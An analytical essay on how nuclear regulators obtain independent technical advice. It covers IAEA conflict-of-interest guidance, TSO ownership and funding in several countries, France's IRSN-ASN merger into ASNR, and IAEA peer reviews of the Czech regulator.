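A second opinion only partly solves the problem. If the two experts disagree, a regulator that can't follow the argument may have to choose between them on reputation, and if they agree, they may both have made the same mistaken assumption. Such a regulator also has little bargaining power over its usual supplier of advice, because it would struggle to recognise a better one.

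A regulator can lose expertise gradually. If it permanently outsources a rare kind of analysis, it has less reason to replace the specialist who used to check that work, and after she retires there may be nobody left who can write a good specification for it. The IAEA advises regulators to pay special attention to transferring knowledge when experienced staff leave, and warns that short-term needs often create pressure to cut or delay training.

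The IAEA's TECDOC-1835 accepts that an external TSO may hold all the safety expertise that regulatory work requires. This may accurately describe some countries, but a regulator with no expertise of its own would fall short of the minimum in GSG-12. GSG-12 carries more weight where the two conflict because it is part of the IAEA's safety standards, whereas TECDOC-1835 presents its contributors' views, which are not necessarily those of the IAEA.

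### A TSO's independence and its other customers

GSG-12 is addressed to the regulator, while TECDOC-1835 looks at the same relationship from the TSO's side. TECDOC-1835 says a TSO must be independent so that it can follow a scientific approach and avoid conflicts of interest. To protect the scientific approach, it recommends that the TSO be managed as an independent organisation, free to set its own objectives, methods and research, rather than fully controlled by the regulator. Paragraph 4.19 of GSR Part 1 also limits the regulator's control, which supports the recommendation even though a publication written from the perspective of TSOs might be expected to favour their autonomy. Reviewers also need to be able to pursue unwelcome lines of inquiry if their advice is to be useful.

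A TSO that is autonomous from the regulator can still have conflicts of interest because of its other customers. TSOs may also advise government ministries and foreign regulators, and some sell services to licensees. An internal TSO usually has a lower risk of conflicts because it works mainly or entirely for its own regulator. However, some internal TSOs also measure radiation doses, calibrate instruments or run quality assurance tests for licensees. The IAEA recommends the same precautions for these TSOs as for external ones.

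The IAEA considers the risk of a conflict of interest high when a regulator's external TSO also supports a licensee, especially if it provides similar services to both. The TSO should have a policy that separates the two kinds of work, and it should tell the regulator about its work for the licensee in advance, while the regulator can still choose another reviewer. If the regulator learns about the tie after the report arrives, it may not have time to have the work redone.

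The IAEA adds four rules for a TSO that works for both sides:

1. **Not the same analyses.** A TSO that helps the regulator to review a new facility may not take part in the applicant's side of the licensing process in any way.
2. **Not the same people.** Experts may not review or approve their own work.
3. **Not the same equipment.** The TSO should use different equipment for each side if it has an equally reliable alternative.
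4. **Not the same tools, software or methods.** This has the same condition, and the staff must also have enough experience with the alternative.

The first two rules address conflicts of interest directly. The other two are at least as useful against honest error as against conflicts of interest, because if an independent reviewer uses the same computer code as the licensee's engineer, a fault in the code will give both the same wrong answer. They are also the rules TSOs most often have to relax, because TSOs and licensees use the same codes in many areas. In such cases, the IAEA's minimum is that different people or teams use the codes independently.

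A TSO that advises a foreign regulator may have a conflict of national interest, one of the five situations listed in GSG-12, if its own country also hopes to sell the reactor. Separating two teams inside the TSO would do little about this, because both would belong to the same country. SEC NRS, a Russian TSO, has helped regulators in countries that are starting nuclear power programmes, including Turkey and Bangladesh, and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety has supported regulators in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. A new regulator may have no other quick way to get experienced advice.

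### A supplier that reviews its own analysis

Suppose a power company wants to run its reactor at a slightly higher output. A research institute calculated the fuel temperatures for the company's safety analysis under a contract that ended last year. The regulator's only fuel specialist can't check the whole analysis in time, so the regulator considers asking the institute to review it.

The regulator first writes the specification. It wants to know whether the fuel would stay within its limits in a list of accidents, and it asks for an independent calculation of the worst one. It then asks the institute to declare its interests. The institute still has an interest to declare, even though its contract with the company has ended. It might read the IAEA's list in GSG-12 as excluding past work, because the list mentions an organisation that "is providing support" to a licensee. But the list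 only gives examples, and the regulator still has to confirm that the institute's other activities would not bias its advice. If the institute found a serious mistake, it would have to admit that it had sold the company a faulty calculation.

The regulator next has to classify the conflict as actual or potential, because under GSG-12 it should eliminate an actual conflict but may manage a potential one. Here the institute would be judging its own calculation, so the conflict is actual and the regulator should look for someone else. This holds even if the institute asks the regulator to manage the conflict, citing a footnote in GSR Part 1 where the IAEA uses "potential" more loosely for organisations that advise both sides.

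The institute may offer to use a different department, with new people and different software. That would satisfy three of the four rules in TECDOC-1835 but still break the first, because the analysis is the same. The separation the IAEA describes in GSG-12 is meant for units that do similar work for the two sides, and it is a much weaker safeguard when one unit would be reviewing the other's work.

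The regulator could look for another supplier among universities or foreign TSOs, or consult a foreign regulator that has already licensed the same type of reactor, though this may take longer. The IAEA warns that translation can cause misunderstandings in highly specialised subjects. The regulator should also tell the company before sharing any proprietary data with a new reviewer. The company may well complain about the delay and point out that the institute could start at once.

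If the search fails, paragraph 4.21 allows the regulator to use the institute under close monitoring. The regulator would be sensible to leave the institute as little of the judgement as possible. For example, the institute could explain its data and methods, while the regulator's fuel specialist decides which assumptions to challenge. A university group could repeat the most important calculation, even if it can't review the whole analysis. If the specialist can't follow the institute's explanation, the monitoring is only a formality, and the regulator would do better to delay the application until it finds a suitable reviewer.

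Whichever option it chooses, the regulator should record the institute's earlier work for the company, its own search for other suppliers, the specialist's objections and the institute's answers. An auditor could then check whether the regulator accepted those answers because they were convincing or because it had no other supplier.

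## How national support organisations are owned, funded and separated from industry

A regulator can choose only from the experts in its country. Some regulators employ these experts directly. Others rely on a dedicated support organisation, on a research institute that also works for industry, or on laboratories they hire for each job. Most countries combine these arrangements, but the main one largely determines who pays the reviewers and who could put pressure on them.

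### Dedicated organisations in Belgium and Germany

Belgium's regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), founded Bel V as a non-profit subsidiary in 2007. Bel V assesses safety cases and inspects nuclear facilities. Its director general told a conference in 2018 that Bel V's work drew on 50 years of experience (IAEA, *Challenges Faced by Technical and Scientific Support Organizations*, 2021). Most of that experience came from AVN, a private inspection organisation whose work Bel V took over in 2008.

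Under the old system, Belgian licensees had to sign a contract with an authorised inspection organisation such as AVN, much as Slovenian licensees still hire their own assessors. Licensees still pay for most of Bel V's work through inspection and assessment charges, but they can't switch to another reviewer. Bel V therefore risks little by writing an adverse report. It has more reason to worry about disappointing FANC, which controls it and receives its advice.

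Germany's main TSO, GRS, is a non-profit company. The federal government owns about 46% of it, and the technical inspection associations known as TÜVs together own another 46%. The states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own just under 4% each. GRS earns most of its income from projects for federal ministries and authorities.

The TÜVs' shares in GRS matter because GRS may have to comment on an assessment that one of its own shareholders wrote. State governments license and supervise nuclear facilities, usually with a TÜV as their technical reviewer, and the federal government oversees the states with help from GRS. The TÜVs also sell testing and certification to industrial companies. GRS is a non-profit company and can't pay dividends, so its shareholders have little direct financial interest in its findings, though they still have voting rights.

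### Research institutes that also serve industry

VTT, a large Finnish research centre, is a limited company owned entirely by the state. It receives a state grant, competes for public research money and sells research to companies. Its nuclear specialists work for both the Finnish regulator, STUK, and the utilities that run the country's power reactors, Fortum and TVO.

VTT has also been a licensee. It ran a small research reactor near Helsinki until 2015 and later hired Fortum to dismantle it. STUK was therefore regulating VTT while receiving technical support from it, and VTT was a customer of a utility whose safety cases it might have to review. State ownership means VTT has no private shareholders to please, but it does not remove these other ties.

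Finland partly addresses this problem by requiring licensees to pay into a state fund for nuclear safety research. VTT carries out much of the research the fund supports. A utility that dislikes one of VTT's findings can cancel a consulting contract but must keep paying into the fund.

Ownership is a much bigger problem at ÚJV Řež, a Czech nuclear research and engineering company. Its majority owner is ČEZ, the utility that runs both Czech nuclear power plants. ČEZ held just over half the shares directly, and its group's stake rose to about 70% in 2022, when it bought another shareholder, the engineering firm Škoda JS. The Czech state owns most of ČEZ. Much of ÚJV's business is engineering and research for nuclear plants, so its largest shareholder is also a major customer.

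ÚJV's research subsidiary, CVR, is one of the 17 TSOs in the IAEA's 2015 data. As a separate company, CVR has its own managers and accounts, but ÚJV can replace those managers. Research institutes usually guard against conflicts of interest by moving a review to different people, but that would not help here because ČEZ would still control the company that employs them. For some subjects, the Czech regulator can instead use SÚRO, a public research institute that it founded.

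The IAEA data also suggest that ownership gets little attention. The summary by Uršič and colleagues has no information on who established CVR, VTT or GRS, or on whether CVR operates for profit. These are among the first things an outsider should ask about a TSO that reviews its owner's reactors.

### Hired laboratories in the United States

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own technical experts but buys many specialised studies from national laboratories such as Sandia, Oak Ridge and Idaho. The Department of Energy owns these laboratories, and private companies or universities run most of them under contract. The department also promotes nuclear power, and its laboratories help companies develop new reactors. The NRC might therefore ask a laboratory to review an application to use a new fuel that the same laboratory had tested for the developer.

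In 1978 Congress added section 170A, on organisational conflicts of interest, to the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC's procurement rules apply it to contractors. Such a conflict exists if a contractor's present or planned interests may bias its advice or give it an unfair competitive advantage. The definition covers planned interests because a firm that hopes to work for a licensee next year may already want to please that licensee.

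A bidder for an NRC contract must disclose any relationship that might create a conflict, and the winner must report new ones that arise during the contract. The NRC can avoid the conflict by choosing someone else, or mitigate it with conditions in the contract, for example by giving the most sensitive work to another supplier.

A standard clause in NRC contracts bars the contractor, while the contract lasts, from supporting a licensee in an NRC review that covers the same or substantially similar work. A contractor that works for the NRC at a licensee's site also may not work for that licensee in the same technical area until a year after the job ends.

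The NRC's top official for operations can waive the conflict-of-interest policy if three conditions hold. The work must be vital to the NRC, no contractor without a conflict can do it satisfactorily, and the NRC must be able to neutralise the conflict through its own review and supervision. To meet the third condition, the NRC must retain enough in-house expertise to review and supervise the work. It must also make the justification for the waiver public.

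The NRC arranges most of its laboratory work through agreements with the Department of Energy rather than ordinary contracts, and it has a separate internal procedure for checking the laboratories' conflicts of interest. Like the rules for companies, this procedure depends on the supplier reporting its other work honestly.

In the 1990s the contractor SAIC advised the NRC on rules for releasing and recycling slightly radioactive material, and certified that it had no conflict of interest. The government later sued, claiming that SAIC had ties to businesses that could profit from such recycling. In 2008 a jury found SAIC liable for fraud and breach of contract. In 2010 an appeals court set aside the fraud verdict because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but it upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract. The NRC's rules already covered the ties at issue, but the agency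 had no simple way to discover what SAIC left out.

### Moving the experts inside the regulator

Japan and France both used to have a large TSO outside the regulator and later merged the two. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011, the Japanese government created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in 2012. In 2014 the NRA absorbed the main external TSO, JNES, to strengthen its own expertise. The NRA still relies on research it commissions from a body it regulates, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs research reactors.

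According to the IAEA, experts inside the regulator have the advantage of already knowing its working methods. But they face no competition from other organisations, so the regulator has to make a special effort to keep their knowledge up to date.

France's merger is more recent and much better documented. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) used to make the regulatory decisions, while a separate public institute, IRSN, did most of the technical assessment. In its summary of the merger bill, the French Sénat described a system with an international reputation for technical quality, independence and openness to the public, in which the two bodies consulted each other constantly despite being separate. IRSN also did research, on which it spent about 39% of its budget in 2019, compared with 52% on technical support and public service, according to Uršič and colleagues.

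The government's main argument for the merger was workload. France planned to build new reactors while many of its existing ones were due for their ten-year safety reviews, and the government expected a single authority to cope better. The title of the merger law also describes the merger as a response to the revival of the nuclear industry. Speeding up the regulator may be a reasonable aim, but it is separate from making the regulator more independent.

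In early 2023, the French government proposed without warning to merge IRSN and ASN. Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire : en pleine réorganisation, l'ASNR alerte sur son manque de moyens* reports that the government dropped the plan during the political conflict over pension reform. The parliamentary office for science and technology, OPECST, revived the idea in July 2023, and the merger became law in May 2024. The new authority, ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale, the merger combined 1,600 IRSN employees with 500 ASN civil servants.

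IRSN's passive dosimetry service, which measures workers' radiation doses with small badges, went to the French atomic energy commission (CEA) rather than to the regulator, ASNR. This kept ASNR from providing a service to nuclear employers. However, the CEA is itself a licensee that ASNR supervises.

### The objections in France

Opponents of the merger objected mainly to putting experts under the people who use their advice. FNEE-CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a paper by a trade union federation, argued that the decision-maker should not control the risk assessment that precedes a decision. Suppose a reviewer in a merged authority thinks a cooling system needs another six months of tests, but her superior has promised the licensee an answer by June. The superior could ask her to reconsider before anyone outside sees her report. If she worked in a separate institute,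 she could finish the report and leave the regulator to overrule it.

The objection is that pressure on the decision-maker, whether from a licensee with a construction schedule or a government that wants new reactors, would reach the expert more easily once both worked in the same organisation. It has little to do with industry money, since IRSN was already independent of the licensees and ASNR is too.

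A text on the bill for the national nuclear transparency committee, which FNEE-CGT (2023) posted online, opposed letting the recipient of an expert opinion decide alone how to publish it. ANCCLI (2024), the association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, wanted a special commission to check whether ASNR's internal rules met French transparency principles and to hold regular hearings, including with civil society.

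### Separation by file

Parliament answered some of these objections in *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (Journal officiel, 2024), which requires one person to be responsible for the expert assessment in a case and another for the decision or draft decision. ASNR must also have an ethics commission, standing groups of outside experts and a scientific council whose members receive no pay. Its internal rules must include measures to prevent conflicts of interest in assessment and research.

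ASNR must publish the results of its expert assessments, normally at the same time as the decisions they support. It can publish them at a different time if the nature of the case justifies it or to help the public take part. When another public authority requests an opinion, that authority decides how to publish it.

The law allows ASNR some ties to industry. ASNR may charge for training, certification, conformity assessments and the use of its research equipment, under ethical rules that it writes itself. It may not run the larger nuclear facilities that need a licence, such as power plants and major research reactors. This avoids the situation in Slovenia, where an institute that advises the regulator also runs a reactor that the regulator supervises.

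The law left the details of the separation to ASNR's internal rules, which its president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, presented to Parliament in January 2025 (OPECST, *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, 2025). For each case, an assessment leader and a case coordinator discuss what the experts should examine and exchange information throughout. They can swap roles on another case, so an engineer might write the expert opinion on one reactor and help prepare the decision on the next.

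Maxime Laisney, a member of parliament who had opposed the merger, doubted that people could keep switching between the two roles. He asked why ASNR did not put the roles in separate units with separate chains of command. Abadie replied that strict separation would stop engineers with the same skills from talking to each other, and that some groups of specialists, such as those who study human and organisational factors, were too small to split.

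Both had a point. Splitting a group of six specialists could leave either half unable to cover the subject when someone is ill. But separation by file offers weaker protection than separate organisations, because a reviewer who will need the case coordinator's cooperation next month has a reason to avoid a dispute now. Dominique Voynet, another member of parliament, was also unconvinced and asked for stricter rules with specific objectives and resources.

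ASNR changed some of its rules before the hearing. The first draft had described assessments as "orders" placed by the department handling the case, which made the experts look like suppliers to the decision-makers. In the final version, ASNR dropped the idea of "orders" and promised to consider safety concerns that experts raise on their own initiative. About three-quarters of the staff are on private contracts. Their representatives approved of the changes but still gave an unfavourable opinion because they believed they had to judge the original draft.

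IRSN issued 200 to 300 expert opinions a year. ASNR said it intended to publish its opinions systematically, but to publish the longer technical reports behind them only in cases of major interest. Restricting the reports matters to anyone checking for bias, because an opinion summarises the analysis and may not show which assumptions the reviewers disputed. ASNR also declined to set a fixed deadline for publishing opinions that do not lead to a decision.

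The standing groups of experts create a more traditional conflict of interest. Their members include employees of licensees, as well as researchers and people from civil society. Abadie argued that this mix of experience was the groups' strength and that members withdrew from subjects in which they had been an interested party. Withdrawal works better for a specific file than for a general question, such as how large a safety margin to require, because the answer to a general question may affect every licensee.

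ASNR's scientists also have research agreements with outside partners. To keep individual researchers out of the resulting conflicts of interest, ASNR gave the power to sign contracts to its scientific director, or to a director general until it filled that post. Researchers no longer negotiate with the partner, but they may still need its data or money to continue their work.

### The merger so far

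Combining the two bodies in practice has taken much longer than changing the law. According to ASNR (2026), the authority has decided how it will publish expert opinions and has recruited a scientific director. But it spent much of its first year on support services. In June 2025 it agreed on principles for reorganising the technical departments, and it planned to present the full structure to staff representatives in spring 2026. By the time of the parliamentary hearing that Public Sénat reported, it expected the representatives' opinion in the autumn. Work to combine the two bodies' computer systems will last until the end of 2029.

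Money has become a more immediate problem. ASNR's *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026), a May 2026 opinion on its own budget, objected to a cut of about €30 million from the €135 million a year it had for everything except salaries. ASNR had little room to save on support costs, so much of the cut fell on technical work, especially research. It also asked for the return of six research posts lost in the merger. An authority asking for money has an interest in describing cuts as harmful, but any organisation would find it hard to absorb the loss of nearly a quarter of this budget.

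The merger did not cause the cuts, and the government could also have reduced the budget of a separate IRSN. But the merger put research and regulation under one management and in one budget programme. When money is short, a licensing decision with a deadline will usually take priority over an experiment that may be useful in ten years.

ASNR has continued to invest in independent evidence, opening facilities at Cadarache in southern France in November 2026 to study passive safety systems. These systems work without pumps or other powered equipment. The aim is to produce the knowledge needed for independent assessments of new reactor designs, according to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026). Without its own experiments, ASNR would have to rely more on data from the companies selling those designs.

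ASNR also still needs outside help, despite having about 2,000 staff. La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reported in October that the authority was looking for an independent firm to review an environmental impact study by the utility EDF for two planned reactors at Gravelines, on the northern coast. ASNR therefore has to screen suppliers for ties to EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear power plants.

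None of these developments shows whether French reviewers have become more willing to compromise. The published opinions could eventually provide some evidence. If they never differed from the decisions, either the experts would always be persuading the decision-makers or the two sides would be settling disagreements before publication. Comparing the published opinions with earlier drafts could help show which, but only someone with access to ASNR's files could do that.

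### The cost of refusing industry work

The designs differ most in who owns the experts and whether they may work for licensees.

| Experts | Owner | Main income | Work for licensees | Internal separation | Who publishes advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNR, France | State | State budget | Some paid services, such as training and certification | Different people assess and decide each case | ASNR, usually with the decision |
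| NRA, Japan | State | State budget | No consulting | Technical experts and decision-makers in one agency | NRA |
| Bel V, Belgium | FANC | Charges on licensees | Inspections and assessments, not consulting | Separate body under FANC's control | Mainly FANC |
| GRS, Germany | Federal government, TÜVs and two states | Public contracts | Mainly serves public clients | Separate company | Client for advice, GRS for research |
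| VTT, Finland | State | State grant, research funds and sales | Yes | Relies on separate project teams | STUK for regulatory reviews, VTT for research |
| ÚJV Řež, Czechia | Mainly ČEZ | Industry contracts and research funds | Yes, a large part of its business | Research subsidiary, CVR | Regulator for its own decisions |
| National laboratories, United States | Department of Energy | Federal funds and contracts | Yes, within conflict rules | Checks for each project | NRC, in its own report series |

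A TSO that refuses industry work has fewer conflicts of interest, but it needs another way to pay for specialists whose time the regulator doesn't fully use. Suppose it needs five fuel experts at a total cost of €1 million a year, while the regulator orders only €600,000 of reviews. Selling the rest of their time to a licensee would keep the team together, but the TSO would then have to assess its own customer's reactors. If it refuses, it needs another €400,000 of public money every year. Without that money, it can afford only three experts, and the other two may well go to work for the licensee.

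A TSO that gives up industry work loses experience as well as income. Engineers who work at power plants learn how equipment fails and which calculations operators find difficult, and some of this knowledge never appears in a safety case. Research can replace part of that experience. According to the IAEA, a TSO with its own research programme costs more to maintain, but it trains new experts and has enough staff to handle increases in the regulator's demand for advice.

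Relying on assessment fees is risky too. In 1980 Slovenia accredited six TSOs with complementary fields of expertise. A 2002 law opened the system to competition, and by 2021 the country had 17. Uršič and colleagues report that their own institute's safety assessments began to decline after the new law. A large plant modernisation had just ended, so competition may not have been the only reason. The institute also had public research money, but some of it was uncertain. Across Slovenia's public funding system, about 90% of long-term research programmes passed their six-yearly re-evaluation, but only about 10% of applications for individual projects succeeded.

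Public funding for research therefore protects independence only if it is fairly stable. The Finnish levy is one way to achieve this, because industry pays it regardless of any particular review. France relies more directly on the annual state budget, and ASNR has already started to seek other funding. In its May 2026 opinion, it asked for permission to hire up to five temporary researchers paid entirely by outside partners. If one of those partners were a licensee, ASNR would be using industry money to maintain the expertise it needs to regulate that licensee.

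## How international peer reviews judge these arrangements

The people who know most about how a country keeps its nuclear experts apart from industry usually work inside that system, which makes it hard for them to judge it impartially. A government that wants an outside opinion can ask the IAEA for an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, in which regulators from other countries spend about two weeks comparing the national system with the IAEA's safety standards. The Czech Republic is a useful test case because it has had two of these missions and a follow-up since 2013, and one of its technical support organisations, the research centre at Řež, belongs to the same group as the utility ČEZ.

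### From invitation to follow-up

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out the procedure. A government first requests a mission, usually two or three years in advance. The IAEA can encourage a country to ask for one but can't insist. The Czech government waited longer than usual, making its request in February 2019 and receiving the team in May 2023, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Czech Republic Final Report* (2023).

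The team leader and an IAEA coordinator meet the regulator six to nine months before the mission to agree on its dates and scope. A government can ask to leave out an agency or type of facility. The IAEA then offers only a limited-scope mission, unless the omission is minor.

The regulator also has to assess itself, which may take nine months or more. It answers questions drawn from the IAEA's standards about whether the right rules exist and whether they are used in practice, then writes a plan to correct the weaknesses it finds. The reviewers should receive all this, with English translations of the relevant documents, at least two months before they travel. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission.

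The regulator's self-assessment matters a great deal because the IAEA intends the mission to be a "peer verification" of it. The reviewers can ask about other things, but they form their first impressions from the regulator's own account of its strengths and weaknesses, and they must submit those impressions two weeks before the mission begins.

A team typically has 12 to 21 experts, mostly senior regulators. The IAEA selects them in consultation with the host country and tries to avoid conflicts of interest. Nobody from the host country may join. The 2023 mission to the Czech Republic had 19 regulatory experts from 18 countries, three IAEA staff members and an observer.

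Once there, the reviewers read more documents, watch the regulator's staff at work and hold interviews, which can include TSOs, research institutes and licensees as well as the regulator. The IAEA prefers the regulator to stay out of the room when reviewers interview a licensee, so that the licensee can speak frankly. It doesn't express the same preference for TSOs, although a TSO that depends on the regulator for contracts has a similar reason to be careful about what it says.

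The team meets every evening to discuss what it has seen and agree on findings. Each finding goes into a box with three parts: what the reviewers observed, the relevant passage in the IAEA's standards, and what they want the host to do. The regulator's liaison officer normally attends these meetings, which probably catches some misunderstandings early but also gives the reviewers little privacy when they discuss a criticism.

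The host gets a preliminary report at the end of the mission and can correct factual errors in it, but can't change the findings. The host then updates its action plan, and two to four years later it should invite a smaller team back to check on progress. The follow-up team can leave a finding open or close it, either because the work is complete or because it is well advanced and the team is confident that the host will finish it. The IAEA recommends repeating the whole cycle every ten years.

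### The classes of finding

Reviewers make a recommendation when the arrangements for meeting an IAEA safety requirement are missing, incomplete or inadequately implemented. They phrase it as something the government or regulator "should" do. Under the 2018 guidelines, they must make one for every failure to meet a requirement.

A suggestion is an idea for improvement that doesn't depend on such a failure. The reviewers may base it on a requirement or an IAEA safety guide, and they use the words "should consider". It is meant mainly to make the regulator think about a different approach.

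A good practice is an arrangement that is clearly better than those generally found elsewhere and that other regulators might copy. In 2013, for example, reviewers credited the Czech Republic with a good practice for its strategy on unregulated radiation risks, such as radon in homes. Reviewers can also approve of something in the report's text without making it a finding.

None of the three is legally binding. The IAEA also warns against comparing regulators by the number of findings they receive, which seems sensible because the scope and the teams vary so much.

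Reviewers examine outside advice mainly in section 3.4 of their report, "Liaison with Advisory Bodies and Support Organizations", where they apply Requirement 20 on the use of expert advice. Sections 3.2 and 3.3, on the regulator's independence and staffing, often also contain relevant evidence. Requirement 20 is one of 36 requirements in a single IAEA standard, and the team has 9 to 15 days to cover ten core subjects, so reviewers cannot spend long on it.

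### An adviser with an operator for an owner

In 2013, an IAEA mission reviewed the Czech nuclear regulator, SÚJB. Two public institutes advised SÚJB on radiation protection and on chemical and biological hazards. For nuclear safety, it hired expert organisations, including the research centre at Řež. The mission's *IRRS Czech Republic Final Report* noted that an operator owned the centre and that SÚJB therefore had to actively manage possible conflicts of interest.

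SÚJB's contracts with advisers already covered the advisers' independence and possible conflicts of interest. But SÚJB had no general procedure, so the protection depended on the terms of each contract.

The reviewers cited the IAEA's rules on advisers' conflicts of interest, which include a duty to look abroad if every suitable adviser at home has a conflict. They recommended that SÚJB write a specific procedure for selecting TSOs and monitoring their work, but not that it look abroad or stop using the centre. In their view, some of the advice "necessarily" came from organisations that were licensees themselves or had links with an operator.

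The reviewers also looked at whether SÚJB could judge the advice it received. It used outside experts especially in materials science, pressurised equipment and thermal hydraulics (the study of how heat and coolant move through a reactor), where its own expertise might be lacking. SÚJB had worked out which core technical skills it needed for new projects, such as choosing sites for reactors, but not yet for all its work. The reviewers made only a suggestion, that SÚJB should consider defining the core skills for every area and making sure its staff had them.

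The ranking is slightly odd, given that screening advisers depends heavily on the regulator's own expertise. The reviewers may have thought that SÚJB had most of the skills but had not written them all down. They separately recommended a long-term staffing strategy, because a number of employees were close to retirement.

### What changed by 2017

SÚJB issued an order on conflicts of interest in technical support at the beginning of 2017, shortly before the follow-up mission. The IAEA's *IRRS Follow up Czech Republic Report* lists its main rules:

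- People who took part in preparing a licensee's submission to SÚJB can't afterwards advise SÚJB as outside experts.
- Contractors that advise SÚJB need its written consent before they make contracts or communicate with licensees or applicants.
- Each contract should name the experts, who have to show that they are independent and competent.
- SÚJB has to approve subcontracts.

A member of SÚJB's staff must also monitor the outside experts throughout the contract. For suitable jobs, the contractor draws up a staged work plan, and SÚJB formally accepts each stage before the next begins.

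These rules are fairly demanding. The control over subcontracts goes further than the appendix to GSG-12, which the IAEA published a year later. The ban on people who helped with a submission is also strict, but its scope is unclear. If it covers any submission a licensee has ever made, it would exclude a large share of the country's reactor specialists. SÚJB probably meant only the submission under review.

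None of the listed rules deals with ownership, so an engineer at Řež, a ČEZ subsidiary, who had never worked on a ČEZ submission could apparently review one. The rule on written consent would do little about this, because ČEZ can influence its subsidiary without a new contract.

The follow-up team closed the recommendation outright because SÚJB had issued and implemented the order. The order was then no more than about six months old, so SÚJB can't have used it for many contracts. The IAEA's account of the decision is good evidence that the procedure existed but rather weak evidence that it worked. The account describes the rules but no case in which they had led SÚJB to reject an adviser or question a piece of advice.

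The team was more cautious about the suggestion on core skills. SÚJB had mapped the skills it needed for radiation protection but was still mapping those for nuclear safety, where it had relied on outside reactor expertise. The team closed the suggestion on the basis of progress and its confidence that SÚJB would complete the work.

### An arrangement that reviewers found adequate

By the 2023 mission, SÚJB's main adviser had become SÚRO, a public radiation protection institute that SÚJB had founded. SÚRO added nuclear safety to its work in 2017 and, according to the IAEA's 2023 report, had been able to cover both subjects since 2020. SÚJB planned to contribute about 150 million Czech crowns (€6 million) in 2023 to SÚRO and its other public institute. SÚJB still used independent experts, specialised companies and research institutes for particular jobs.

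SÚJB also had an internal instruction on avoiding conflicts of interest in technical support, presumably derived from the 2017 order. The reviewers interviewed SÚRO's managers about its funding, its work for SÚJB and its own measures against conflicts. They concluded that SÚJB's relationships with its support organisations were clearly described and did not compromise its ability to evaluate safety matters independently, and they made no recommendation or suggestion on the subject.

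This was an improvement on depending on a utility's subsidiary, but the 2013 recommendation probably wasn't the main cause. SÚJB told the reviewers that year that it wanted a permanent TSO, and it already had a tender open for one. It said it wanted to get expert support more quickly and systematically, mainly because the country expected to build new reactors. SÚJB seems to have separated its advice from the industry more because it was short of capacity than because of any concern about bias.

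The reviewers' conclusion is also mostly about the regulator's independence. SÚRO depends on SÚJB for money, so its experts might hesitate to contradict the regulator. In 2013, reviewers noted that SÚJB funded a substantial part of its two institutes' budgets but did not control them directly. The 2023 team seems to have been satisfied with the relationship, though its report doesn't cover what would happen if SÚRO and SÚJB disagreed about a reactor.

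The 2023 team was less satisfied with staffing. In 2013, reviewers had named transport safety as one of the areas where SÚJB had few staff. SÚJB then wrote a long-term staffing strategy, and the follow-up team closed the 2013 recommendation in 2017. In 2023, the division responsible for transport safety had no specialist inspectors. The 2023 team, which included a transport specialist from the British nuclear regulator (ONR (2023)), recommended that SÚJB identify its staffing needs and plan to meet them.

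New circumstances explain some of this. The Czech government was now considering up to four more large reactors as well as smaller ones, and nuclear specialists were hard to hire. SÚJB had also recognised the problem in its self-assessment. Still, the 2017 team had closed the earlier recommendation largely on the basis of a strategy and an action plan rather than additional inspectors.

| Mission | What the reviewers observed | Finding | Follow-up |
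|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Some advisers had ties to operators, and SÚJB had no general procedure for this | Recommendation to write one | Closed in 2017 after SÚJB issued an order |
| 2013 | SÚJB had defined its core skills only for some areas | Suggestion to define them for all areas | Closed in 2017 on progress and confidence |
| 2013 | Staff were nearing retirement and SÚJB had no long-term strategy | Recommendation to adopt one | Closed in 2017 after SÚJB adopted a strategy |
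| 2023 | A public TSO covered nuclear safety, and SÚJB had an instruction on conflicts | None | None |
| 2023 | SÚJB lacked some specialists and expected more work | Recommendation to plan for sufficient staff | Normally due by 2027 |

### Why reviewers ask for procedures

In these three reports, the reviewers asked for a written procedure and more in-house skill, but never for the adviser to be separated from its owner. All three reports are about one country, and two deal with the same set of findings, so they can't show what IRRS teams usually recommend. Reviewers might recommend something different for a country with a different arrangement.

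At least one review suggests that reviewers do ask for separation in other circumstances. After a mission to Slovakia in 2022, the IAEA announced that the team wanted more functional independence and more resources for the radiation protection departments of the public health authorities and the transport ministry. But those departments are themselves regulators, and asking a government to protect its own regulator from interference is quite different from asking a utility to sell a research company.

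The IAEA's method also favours procedures. Its guidelines require reviewers to accept different national approaches that are compatible with the standards, and the standards allow a regulator to use an adviser with a conflict if it has no alternative. Recommendations should be specific and achievable. A procedure meets both requirements because the regulator can write one without new legislation or much money, and the follow-up team can easily check that it exists. It is much harder to check in two weeks whether a reviewer at Řež softens her criticism of ČEZ.

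A review team could go somewhat further than the team in Prague did. For example, it could choose a few past assessments by an adviser with industry ties, read the drafts and ask the regulator's specialists what they had challenged. The guidelines encourage reviewers to ask for examples of work, so nothing obvious prevents this. Language would be a difficulty, because the host translates only the relevant parts of the documents it refers to, and most of the team could make little use of a technical assessment in Czech.

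Even that would fall well short of the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because an IRRS team reviews the system that produces technical judgements and doesn't repeat the judgements. The IAEA's forum for TSOs has developed a separate questionnaire that a country can use to compare its TSO strategy with the agency's 2018 reference work (IAEA). The questionnaire covers TSOs more closely than a general mission can, but it too is a self-assessment.

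### The reviewers' own interests

An IRRS mission has some of the weaknesses of the arrangements it examines. The host invites the reviewers, helps set the scope and has a say in who comes. For example, the IAEA selects the team leader "in conjunction with" the host. A regulator that expected a humiliating report could delay the invitation.

The European Union (EU) nuclear safety directive requires member states to assess their regulatory systems and invite an international peer review at least every ten years, and to report the results to the European Commission and the other member states. That makes it hard for an EU country to avoid review altogether. But the duty covers only "relevant segments" of the national system, and it doesn't apply to countries such as Japan, Canada or the United States.

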